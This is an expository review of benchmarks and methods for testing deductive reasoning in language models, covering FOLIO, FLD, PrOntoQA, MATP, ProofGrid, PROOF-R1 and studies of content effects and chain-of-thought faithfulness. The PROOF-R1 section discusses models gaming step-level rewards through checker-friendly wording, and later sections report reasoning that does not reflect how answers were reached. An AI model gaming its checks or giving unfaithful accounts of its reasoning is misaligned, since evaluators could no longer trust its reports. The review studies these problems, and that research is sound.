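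Scores on FOLIO are lower partly because some of its reference formulas are wrong. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues examined 302 premises on which both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had failed in every run, and found errors in 93 of the reference formulas. For "Some musicians love music", the reference was ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), the same mistake as in the story about the Schengen visa. o3-mini correctly used ∧, but its formula was counted as an error. If o3-mini was right in all 93 cases, its true score is about 86%. Measured accuracy also rose when Brunello and colleagues corrected the validation set.

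Some of the errors in MALLS come from the instructions for the people who checked the formulas. The checkers were told that →, ∧ and ↔ are sometimes interchangeable, and that ∃x (Turtle(x) ↔ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) is an acceptable translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". That formula is true if anything exists that is not a turtle and has no shell, such as a teapot. A model that correctly writes "for every x, if x is a turtle, x has a shell and can swim" would fail an equivalence test against it.

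A model might also do well because it has memorized FOLIO, which is public. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues therefore added tasks with newly generated formulas. In one, the model picks the correct formula from a set that also contains up to eight versions with one error each. On the textbook sentences, o3-mini was right every time and GPT-4o-mini 88% of the time. In another, the model ranks seven formulas by how close they are in meaning to the sentence, and must put the two correct ones first and two versions of the negation last. o3-mini succeeded on 89% of the textbook sentences and GPT-4o-mini on 32%.

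The low scores on the ranking task may partly reflect how it defines closeness. The negation of "all cats are animals" is "some cat is not an animal", which must be ranked last. But one of the single-error versions could be "no cat is an animal", which many people would consider further from the original. A model that ranked the formulas this way would fail the item despite interpreting them all correctly. Qwen3-30B's results fit this explanation. On the textbook sentences, it put the two correct formulas first 91% of the time, but the two negations last only 62% of the time.

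## Checking the proof a model writes

A model can give the right label without a correct proof. When Morishita and colleagues tested GPT-4 on FLD in 2023, it labeled 52.4% of the items correctly, but it also gave a correct proof for only 12.8% of the items. About three quarters of its correct labels therefore came without a correct proof.

### Proof accuracy on FLD

Each line of an FLD proof cites its support and states what follows from it. In the hamburger item from the section on generated items, fact 1 is that no earthquake occurs, fact 2 is that the hamburger runs if no earthquake occurs, and fact 3 is that Peter answers and the year ends. The hypothesis is that the hamburger runs and Peter answers. In FLD's format, the proof looks roughly like this:

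| Support | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| fact 1 and fact 2 | step 1: the hamburger runs |
| fact 3 | step 2: Peter answers |
| step 1 and step 2 | the hypothesis |

The model then adds the label, here "proved". A proof by contradiction also has a line that introduces an assumption and a later line that withdraws it.

Morishita and colleagues measure proof accuracy more strictly than earlier work did, and they describe the task as generating exactly the one reference proof. Requiring an exact match can reject a sound argument, for example one that merges two basic steps.

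The table shows their results on FLD, which has proofs up to three levels deep, and on FLD★, a harder version with proofs up to eight levels deep.

| Model | FLD: label | FLD: label and proof | FLD★: label | FLD★: label and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.4% | 12.8% | 49.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 2.0% |
| T5, trained on FLD | 91.6% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 44.4% |

T5 is much smaller and older than GPT-4, but it was trained on 30,000 examples, while GPT-4 had ten in its prompt. GPT-4 may therefore have lost some points because it had too few examples to learn the size and form of the steps that FLD requires.

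Guessing explains part of the gap between labels and proofs. Suppose GPT-4 could prove 12.8% of the items and guessed the labels of the rest. A third of the guesses would be right, so it would label about 42% of all items correctly, which leaves 10 points of the gap unexplained.

GPT-4 also rarely answered "unknown", although a third of the items have that label. If it never gave that answer, it could get at most 66.7% of the labels right, and a score of 52.4% would mean that it was right on 79% of the other items. Guessing randomly between "proved" and "disproved" would be right on 50% of them. So GPT-4 could often tell whether the label was "proved" or "disproved" without writing an acceptable proof. Its argument may have been partly right, the metric may have rejected some sound proofs, or the text may have contained clues to the label.

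The results for T5 provide some evidence of such clues. After training on only 300 examples from the first release of FLD★, it wrote no correct proofs for items at depths 4 to 8, but it labeled 70% to 77% of them correctly. After training on 30,000 examples, it wrote more correct proofs, mostly at shallow depths, but its label accuracy at depth 8 was only 45.2%, compared with 71.1% after training on 300. Perhaps the model trained on more examples had learned to answer "unknown" when it couldn't find a proof.

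When Morishita and colleagues read GPT-4's proofs, they found conclusions that didn't follow from the cited facts, steps that relied on distractors, and misreadings of connectives, especially double negations. GPT-4 also tended to avoid answering "unknown". The FLD prompt may have contributed to this, since its instruction to think step by step "to the hypothesis" suggests there is a route to it. GPT-5.4, by contrast, overused "unknown" on QMFOL with reasoning switched off.

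### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Comparing a model's proof with a reference proof shows that the argument went wrong but not where. Saparov and He (2023), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed PrOntoQA so that a program can judge every step. The premises follow a few fixed sentence patterns, such as "every gorpus is a zumpus", and so does the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples. Because models imitate these examples, a program can parse each sentence of a model's proof into a formula.

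Suppose the premises are that Max is a gorpus, every gorpus is a zumpus, every gorpus is a sterpus, and every zumpus is a romrus. The model has to show that Max is a romrus. After "Max is a gorpus", it might continue in several ways:

| Next sentence | Valid? | Atomic? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max is a zumpus. | yes | yes | yes |
| Max is a romrus. | yes | no, it skips a step | yes |
| Max is a sterpus. | yes | yes | no, it is misleading |
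| Max is a numpus. | no | – | – |

Saparov and He tested models from the GPT-3 family and found that most individual steps were valid. The models had more trouble choosing between steps when several were valid. They often took a misleading one and did not systematically explore the others. A person who had concluded that Max is a sterpus and then found no rule about sterpuses would go back and try the zumpus rule.

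This result applies to very easy steps, because PrOntoQA needs only one inference rule. On FLD, which has about ten, GPT-4 made invalid steps as well as poor choices.

PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 successor by Saparov, Pang and colleagues, adds more rules. Its test items are "out of distribution" (OOD), meaning that they differ from the worked examples in the prompt. They may need longer proofs, or combinations of rules that the examples show only separately. The models handled new combinations fairly well but had difficulty with longer proofs. They also needed explicit examples to write proofs by cases or by contradiction, which both begin with a temporary assumption. GPT-4 had the same difficulty with FOLIO's story about Greyhound and the Boeing 707.

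### Checking free-form reasoning with MATP

Most chains of thought don't keep to a few sentence patterns, so a simple parser can't check them. Zheng and colleagues use a language model as the translator in their system MATP, whose name stands for "multi-step automatic theorem proving". It works as follows:

1. The model under test reads the premises and a hypothesis, writes its reasoning, and answers "true" or "false". MATP leaves out items labeled "unknown".
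2. A program splits the reasoning into sentences and removes those that contain words such as "possible" or "not necessarily".
3. GPT-4o translates the premises, the remaining sentences and the hypothesis together, which makes it more likely that a property keeps the same name throughout.
4. The prover Vampire tests whether the premises prove each sentence, disprove it, or do neither.
5. The program collects the proved sentences, skipping any that follow from those already collected, and tests whether the collection by itself proves or disproves the hypothesis, as the label requires.

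Each response then falls into one of six classes.

| Class | Answer | Do all the steps follow from the premises? | Do the correct steps settle the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | yes | yes |
| T2 | right | no | yes |
| T3 | right | yes | no |
| T4 | right | no | no |
| F1 | wrong | yes | not used |
| F2 | wrong | no | not used |

In a T2 response to a ProofWriter item, GPT-4o correctly argued that the dog needs the bear because the tiger eats the dog, but it also claimed without support that the dog eats itself. In a T3 response, GPT-3.5 had to judge the hypothesis that Fiona is not big, but it argued that Anne is big and happened to give the right answer. In a T4 response, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output based its proof on a fact it had invented. In some F1 responses, the reasoning was better than the answer. GPT-4o, for example, correctly derived that Bob is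 white and then gave the wrong verdict.

Zheng and colleagues applied MATP to 10,830 responses, one from each of ten models on each of 1,083 items. On PrOntoQA-OOD, reasoning models and general models had similar answer accuracy, but the reasoning models' arguments were much better. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses there were in T1, meaning that both the answer and the argument were correct. Llama 3.1 8B was also often right, but frequently without a valid proof. Llama 3.1 70B did better, though not as well as the reasoning models. On ProofWriter, even the reasoning models gave some right answers without a complete proof.

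### What a MATP verdict means

MATP tests whether a sentence follows from the premises, but not whether it follows from the reasons the model gives for it. Suppose the model's entire reasoning about Max is "Max is a romrus." This sentence follows from the premises, so the program collects it, and it settles the hypothesis by itself. The published procedure would put this response in T1 even though it contains no argument. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, in which some of their T1 responses skip steps. MATP may therefore fail to flag some right answers that lack a proper argument.

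Other features of the method make sound arguments look faulty. The method removes sentences that contain certain words, including "contradict", but a proof by contradiction depends on a line such as "this contradicts premise 3, so Fiona is not kind". Such a proof might also begin with "suppose Fiona is kind", which the premises don't prove, and the published method has no separate category for assumptions. It could therefore place a flawless proof by contradiction in T2, T3 or T4.

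Removing hedged sentences can also help a model. If the model writes "it is possible that Fiona is kind" and then treats this as a fact, the program deletes the hedged sentence, where the mistake began.

Translation errors also cause wrong verdicts. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is true by logic alone. GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't imply. MATP therefore counted the step as an error and put the response in T2 instead of T1.

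If the formulas don't run, or if they give the hypothesis a label that differs from the stated one, GPT-4o translates the whole response again. MATP excludes the response after three failed attempts. It excluded about 1% of the responses on PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter but 31.9% on FOLIO. Difficult sentences and wrongly labeled stories are probably overrepresented among the excluded FOLIO responses. Even when the labels match, some formulas may be wrong. GPT-4o also translates the premises separately for each response, so MATP may check two models' arguments about the same story against different formulas.

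In one test of MATP's accuracy, Zheng and colleagues labeled the steps of 600 responses by hand and compared MATP's verdicts with those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 acting as judges. MATP's macro-F1 was between 84% and 94%, depending on the benchmark, while GPT-4o's was between 45% and 49%. GPT-4o was probably wrong less often than these scores suggest, because macro-F1 gives each label equal weight. When nearly all steps are correct, a few mistakes on a rare label can halve the score.

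The second test started with 200 correct PrOntoQA-OOD proofs, of which 50 were left unchanged and 150 were altered in known ways, for example by removing a key step. MATP classified 99% of the 200 resulting proofs correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. This comparison is fairer because each of the classes T1 to T4 had 50 items, but PrOntoQA-OOD's template sentences are much easier to translate than ordinary prose.

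### ProofGrid: proofs without English

In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the model formulas and ask for a formal proof, so no translation is needed. The logic is propositional, so letters such as A and B stand for whole statements and there are no quantifiers. It is narrower than the first-order logic of FOLIO or FLD. Most of the 15 tasks use NDL, a small proof language that the prompt explains in a few pages with examples. In some tasks the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one, restores hidden parts or fills a gap.

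One of the easier writing problems has these premises:

| | Premise |
|---|---|
| 1 | (B ↔ C) → (C ∧ (B ∨ ¬A)) |
| 2 | B → A |
| 3 | A → ¬(B → ¬C) |
| 4 | (A → B) ∧ (¬C ∨ A) |

The goal is to prove A ∧ C. The hard part is A, which we can prove by contradiction. Suppose A is false. Then B is false by premise 2, and C is false by the second half of premise 4. Since B and C are both false, B ↔ C is true, and premise 1 gives C, which is a contradiction. So A is true. Premise 3 then implies that B → ¬C is false, which is possible only if B and C are both true, so A ∧ C is true.

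GPT-5 tried to derive A from ¬C ∨ A by considering the two cases. There is nothing to prove if A holds, but in the ¬C case it asserted A without deriving it, and the proof checker stopped there because A had not yet been established. The plan lacked the proof by contradiction, so correcting the notation could not have fixed it.

Many other proofs failed for trivial reasons. NDL parses p ∧ q ∧ r as p ∧ (q ∧ r), so the left part of this formula is p. In one otherwise sound proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the left part to be p ∧ q, and a strict checker rejected the whole proof.

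Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore wrote a second, tolerant checker. It repairs missing braces and semicolons, treats ¬¬p as p, ignores the order of the parts in "and" and "or", and accepts a rule that extracts the left part of a formula where the model needed the right. It stops at the first serious error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from what the proof has established. These are the scores of some of the 24 models on the 400 problems of the easiest writing task:

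| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The tolerant checker raised scores by 19 points on average. It made little difference to GPT-4o, whose proofs usually had deeper faults, or to Claude Opus 4.5, which made few mistakes. Models between these two gained the most because they often had the right plan but wrote it down incorrectly.

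The tolerant score is the better measure of deduction, since misplacing a semicolon isn't a mistake in logic. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou also give an argument for the strict score. NDL's rules are short and resemble those of many programming languages, so a model that can't follow them after seeing examples arguably fails at a basic kind of reasoning. Even the tolerant checker rejects some nearly correct proofs. In a proof with two cases, for example, the conclusion follows if one case leads to it and the other leads to a contradiction, but the checker requires both cases to end in the same statement.

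These results are almost the reverse of PrOntoQA's, where models took valid steps but chose the wrong ones. Many ProofGrid models chose a good plan but failed to carry it out. Differences between the tests may explain much of this. Each step in PrOntoQA is as easy as possible, so planning mistakes stand out. Most problems in ProofGrid's easiest proof-writing task have at most three letters, and so at most eight combinations of true and false, but the model has to write the proof in a notation it has never used.

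Checking proofs can also reveal differences between models that score about the same on final answers. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems scored by final answer, DeepSeek V3.1 got 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91%. On the ProofGrid writing task, scored with the tolerant checker, DeepSeek got 49% and Gemini got 94%. The two tests also differ in content, so proof checking may not account for the whole contrast.

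The easiest proof-writing task no longer separates the strongest models, but the harder ones left more room for improvement. On one of them, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. In the extended 2026 report on ProofGrid, no model could solve the most difficult tasks, which require keeping track of many interacting constraints. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so this limit may already be out of date.

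*FOL-Traces* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2026) uses similar completion tasks for first-order logic, based on a large collection of reasoning checked by a program. Five reasoning models identified a hidden logical operation at most about 45.7% of the time and supplied two missing steps about 27% of the time. Completing someone else's argument can be harder for a model than writing its own, because it can't choose the approach.

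### When a model rejects its own step

ProofGrid also tests whether a model accepts steps from its own proofs when they are presented separately. A program extracts an inference from one of the proofs, and the model must judge whether the conclusion follows. For GPT-5's failed proof above, the question would be whether ¬C, together with the premises and anything else established by that point, entails A.

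Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject invalid steps that they had used in their own proofs. Their *Epistemic Stability Index* measures how well a model's judgments when writing a proof agree with its judgments when checking the steps. They report that even top models with high scores on a single task can be quite inconsistent between tasks.

A model can therefore write an invalid step even when it is able to detect the error. It may lose track of what it has established in a long proof, or it may assert a statement because its plan requires it at that point. GPT-5's claim that A holds in both cases looks like the second kind of error. If the model can detect the bad step when shown it alone, having it recheck each step separately might catch the mistake, but GPT-5 would still have needed to find the proof by contradiction.

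A model that reliably spots invalid steps in other people's proofs may still write invalid steps in its own, so proof checking and proof writing have to be scored separately.

### Training on the checks

A program that can grade each step of a proof can also reward each step during training. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in PROOF-R1, which trains models by reinforcement learning. The model tries many responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It receives the premises in both English and logic. It can write free-form analysis first, but must then give a proof in which every step states its support, its conclusion and the inference rule it uses.

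Suppose the premises are that managers have access to a building, engineers have access too, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might conclude that Alex has no access, citing the rule about managers and the fact that Alex is not one. A solver rejects this step because both cited premises could be true even if Alex has access. The solver accepts the step if the model instead concludes that Alex has access, citing the rule about engineers and the fact that Alex is one.

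Each step gets a reward that depends on how many checks it passes:

| Result of the checks | Reward |
|---|---|
| The step is malformed. | 0 |
| It is well formed, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the cited support. | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step misuses the named rule or makes no real progress. | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check. | 1 |

A later step can cite only premises and conclusions that have already passed. This rule rejects a true sentence with the wrong support, which MATP could count as correct. The program also traces the final answer back through its citations and, if the answer is right, gives credit only to the steps it depends on. Adding valid but irrelevant steps to a correct proof therefore earns the model no extra credit.

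Zhang and colleagues trained models on ProverQA and tested them on other ProverQA items, ProofWriter, and a small part of FOLIO. The table gives results before and after training.

| Model and test | Right answers | Steps that follow from their support | Steps that also fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ProverQA | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
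| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |

The FOLIO percentages imply a test of only 51 items with three responses each, so the gain in correct answers on FOLIO is three responses out of 153.

Another experiment shows that accurate answers don't guarantee sound proofs. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without the step checks and tested it on ProverQA's hard items. It got 90.3% of the answers right, close to the full method's 92.6%, but only 57.7% of its steps fitted the named rule, compared with 90.2% for the full method.

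These step scores are less useful for testing the trained model, because the same kinds of check supplied its reward. A model can raise them by learning to reason better or by learning to write steps in the form the checker accepts. The last column of the table is the most vulnerable to this second effect. An untrained model may draw a valid conclusion but misname the rule, and training would correct the name without improving the deduction. The score for whether a conclusion follows from its support depends less on such conventions, but a model can also raise it by citing extra premises, since adding premises never makes a valid step invalid.

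Zhang and colleagues ruled out one way of gaming the score, exploiting a bug in the solver. They rechecked the steps of Qwen2.5-7B, another of their models, with three other programs and got the same pass rates as with Z3. Z3 and the solver cvc5 agreed in all 30,934 cases where both returned a verdict. This is good evidence that the solver applies the criterion correctly, though the criterion may still reward writing habits.

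A high pass rate for steps doesn't guarantee that most whole proofs are correct, because errors accumulate over a long proof. Nobody checks the free-form analysis that comes before the proof, so the model may find the answer there by unsound reasoning and then construct a valid proof for it. Such a proof still establishes the answer if the formulas are faithful to the English, but it doesn't show whether the written steps caused the model to choose that answer.

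The improvement on other benchmarks is better evidence that the training taught some deduction. Answer accuracy on ProofWriter rose by 14 points although the model had trained only on ProverQA, and some of the FOLIO proofs need rules for "for all" and "there exists" that the training didn't include. But Zhang and colleagues graded the proofs on both benchmarks in the format the model had practiced. A more independent test would use a different proof language and checker, such as ProofGrid's, and report the strict and tolerant scores separately to distinguish errors in notation from errors in logic.

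## Whether a high score shows deductive reasoning

Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 99.0% of QMFOL's items correctly, which makes it tempting to say that it reasons deductively. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model labels nearly all the items correctly.
2. It gets the labels by deducing them from the premises, by using surface patterns in the items, by relying on knowledge of the world, or by remembering the items from its training.
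3. Surface patterns don't explain the score.
4. World knowledge doesn't explain it.
5. Memory doesn't explain it.
6. So the model deduces the labels from the premises.

The argument is valid. It works by elimination, like the proof that Tom is an Ocellated turkey. But premises 3 to 5 need evidence, and premise 2 is too simple, because a model may deduce the label of an easy item and guess on a hard one. So it is better to ask how much of a score each rival explanation accounts for.

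### Surface patterns

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model that scored almost perfectly without having learned to deduce. Their problems contain facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a question about whether Alice has some property. A proof takes at most six steps, and any statement that can't be proved from the facts and rules counts as false.

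The model was BERT, an early language model that here outputs a label without writing any steps. Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT is large enough for the task. They set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first applies the rules once, and this version solved every problem. They then trained BERT in the usual way on random problems, which they generated by two methods:

- **Rules first:** the program draws facts and rules at random, then works out what they prove.
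- **Labels first:** the program decides at random which properties are true, then draws facts and rules that agree with this.

Both methods can produce any problem of this type, so a model that had learned to apply the rules should do well on both.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules first | rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| rules first | labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
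| labels first | labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| labels first | rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on a mixture of both kinds didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a slightly altered labels-first set, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%.

The number of rules is part of the explanation. Adding a rule can make more properties provable but never fewer, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, "true" is clearly the more common answer once a problem has over 40 rules. A model can therefore beat chance by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues could remove this pattern by rebalancing the data, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all together is infeasible.

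The result is a strong objection to treating a high score as evidence of deductive reasoning when the test items come from the same generator as the training items. Many early RuleTaker scores were obtained this way. The objection applies less directly to a chatbot with no special training on the benchmark, since it has had little opportunity to learn patterns in the generator's items.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, gave both kinds of problem to open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy on labels-first problems fell to about 50% once a proof needed two steps. When they could write out their steps, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both kinds, as we would expect from a model that applies the rules. However, the prompt gave the method (start from the facts, apply rules, repeat),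 so the test shows that Qwen 3 can carry out a method of deduction but doesn't show that it would have chosen one without being told.

Vompa and Tammet also weakened the patterns in training data by pairing each problem with a near copy that has the opposite answer. Their program makes the copy by, for example, removing a rule that the proof needs and adding a similar one that doesn't help. The correlation between the number of rules and the answer was 0.28 in the original rules-first data and 0.02 in the combined data. Pairs like these would also make a good test, because a model that relies on surface features will tend to give both problems the same answer.

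Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, generated 7,000 items whose only logical words are "not", "or" and "if". They later found that a simple rule based on patterns in the wording, with no training, labels 71.8% of the test items correctly, a higher score than six of the ten models they tested. The rule answers "uncertain" if the hypothesis doesn't appear in the premises. Otherwise, it answers "true" or "false" depending on whether the hypothesis is worded as a negation.

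Half of this rule is good logic. Consistent premises can't settle a simple sentence that they never mention, so "uncertain" is the right answer in that case. The other half is a guess. To see whether models relied on it, Chen and colleagues rescored them on the items where the rule fails:

| | All items | True and false items | Items where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
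| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

Every model scores lower in the last column than in the first. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the shortcut, but most of it comes from easy "uncertain" items rather than from guessing. More than four fifths of the items where the rule fails have the answer "true" or "false", and these are harder for models anyway, so the middle column is a fairer comparison with the last. GPT-5.5 scores two points lower in the last column than in the middle one, while GPT-4o scores four points higher. DeepSeek-R1 scores eight points lower, but it answered only 350 items, and the rule fails on fewer than a hundred of those.

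### Knowledge of the world

The simplest way to test premise 4 is to remove the premises from an item and ask the question anyway. Chen and colleagues did this with five benchmarks, including CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relations, and LogiQA 2.0, which comes from the Chinese civil service exam.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4 without premises | Llama 3 70B without premises |
|---|---|---|---|
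| CLUTRR | 6.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| ProofWriter | 33.3% | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| JustLogic | 33.3% | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| FOLIO | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0% | 52.1% | 48.3% |

World knowledge clearly helps on LogiQA 2.0. The evidence that it helps on FOLIO is weaker than it looks, because always answering "true" scores 38.5% on the test set. World knowledge doesn't help overall on JustLogic, because a program fills the arguments with random sentences from a large database. In one item, the premises are that relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that either would mean fertilizers contain phosphorus. The conclusion that fertilizers contain phosphorus follows, and it happens to be true, but in other items the correct answer contradicts the facts.

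This test shows how far knowledge gets a model on its own. It can't show whether knowledge distorts a model's judgment when the premises are there. Psychologists call that distortion a *content effect* and have long studied it in people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this pair of arguments:

- All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
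- All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

When two arguments have the same invalid form, people are far more likely to accept the one with the more believable conclusion. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues tested people and several models of the time, including GPT-3.5, on new arguments and found the same bias in both.

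Newer models still have the bias when they answer immediately, but it shrinks when they write out their reasoning. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) had models judge whether two-premise arguments were valid. Half the arguments had true conclusions ("some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("some dogs are cats").

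| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| invalid | false | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The content effect is measured as the gain in accuracy when the conclusion's truth value fits the right answer, meaning true for valid arguments and false for invalid ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answers immediately, the gain is 39.1 points on valid arguments (100.0 − 60.9) and 30.5 on invalid ones (98.0 − 67.5), an average of about 35. When it writes out its steps, the average drops to about 10. For Qwen3-14B, it drops from 21 points to between one and two.

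The models' internal representations of validity and truth still overlapped. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over the arguments it called valid, then subtracted the average for those it called invalid, which gave a "validity" direction in the space of the model's internal states. They computed a "truth" direction the same way, using statements the model called true or false. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid.

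SemEval-2026 Task 11 was a research competition on reducing content effects. The organizers write that these effects suggest formal reasoning in language models is "inherently entangled" with world knowledge. "Inherently" seems too strong, given how much written steps reduce the effect. Training can reduce it too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arguments in which placeholders replaced the real-world terms. The model judged 96.34% of the competition's English arguments correctly, with a content effect of 2.15 points.

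The competition penalizes even a small bias heavily. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the score is accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)). Li and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 96.34% and a content effect of 2.15, so its score is 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15), or about 44.9.

A content effect shows that something besides deduction influences a model's answer. People can reason deductively and still show content effects, so the effect doesn't prove that a model isn't deducing. The influence depends on the model and the topic. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, has trouble with QMFOL's mathematics items.

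### Memorized items

FOLIO has been public since 2022, so its stories and labels may be in the training data of later models. Its wrong labels could help reveal this, because a model that reasons well should not reproduce them. Morishita and colleagues cite earlier research in which models solved famous arithmetic problems but failed when the numbers or names changed. Some models also solved coding tests from before their training cutoff but not more recent ones.

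The best protection against memorization is to use new items. Anyone can generate a fresh JustLogic test set if the old one leaks. QMFOL's items were new when the models took the test, so memory of those items can't explain why two models scored above 97%. Premise 5 is therefore the easiest of the three to defend, at least for generated benchmarks.

A model may be familiar with a type of test item even when the items themselves are new. JustLogic's generator is public, and Chen and colleagues warn that developers could train a model on its templates and argument forms. Whether such training undermines a score depends on what the model learns. The score is misleading if the model learns that hypotheses worded as negations are usually false, but a model that learns to argue by cases has learned some logic, as a student does from exercises.

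Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that stored knowledge explains some high scores in mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, yet it usually ranks in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid, where problems consist only of symbols. But stored knowledge explains at most part of this gap, because ProofGrid also requires an unfamiliar notation, and o4-mini's score on the easiest writing task nearly doubled when the checker tolerated small slips.

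### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that writes a valid proof before its answer may not have used the proof to reach that answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning leads to the answer, using three reasoning models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. They cut off each model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately.

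Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, called the *commitment boundary*, and then stayed high. The position of the jump depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The reasoning after the jump often looked like careful checking, but it rarely changed the answer.

They also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems and asked for the answer again:

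| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps clearly matter, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between early and late steps. A model with altered late steps could still read the intact early ones, whereas a model with altered early steps had only those to work from. Scalena and colleagues also left out every problem that a model could answer correctly without any steps. Written steps may make no difference on easy deductive items, which many models can answer without them.

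Models are more likely to skip steps when a problem has a shortcut. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on small arithmetic problems, some of which contain a number that makes the result easy to predict. If the last operation is multiplication by zero, for instance, the earlier steps don't matter. The models relied less on their intermediate steps in such cases.

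The models may still be deducing internally and writing the steps down afterward. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations of why written steps help: the model reasons through the text itself, the text merely gives the model more time to compute, or the model reasons in internal states that the text only partly reflects. On some tasks, replacing the steps with meaningless filler preserves much of the benefit, which favors the second explanation. Wang considers the third the best supported overall, partly because researchers can sometimes detect the answer in a model's internal states before it appears in the text. But Wang also acknowledges that few experiments hold the amount of computation constant, so the evidence can't yet clearly distinguish the three.

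A proof that passes a check shows that the conclusion follows from the formulas, even if the model guessed the answer first. Mathematicians often become convinced of a theorem long before they can prove it, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason. But the written steps help us predict how a model will behave on the next problem, or find out why it made a mistake, only if they reflect what happened inside it.

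### Skills that carry over

If a model has learned to deduce, practice on one kind of problem should help with others. Morishita and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 70B on FLDx2, whose sentences are random combinations of words. They then compared the model with the original on tests of several kinds:

| Kind of test | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| logic | 30 points |
| mathematics and coding | 10 points |
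| judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another | 6 points |
| a broad collection of difficult tasks (BBH) | 5 points |
| other tasks | 2 points |

These are the best results in each group, so typical gains were smaller. The gain in logic is the largest, but the gains in mathematics and coding are better evidence, because some of the logic benchmarks closely resemble the training items. Random sentences about nonexistent stars can't teach a model algebra, so it must have learned something more general. That may well be deduction, but it could also be a habit that helps with deduction, such as working in small steps or checking every condition before drawing a conclusion. FLDx2 includes near-miss distractors designed to teach that kind of checking.

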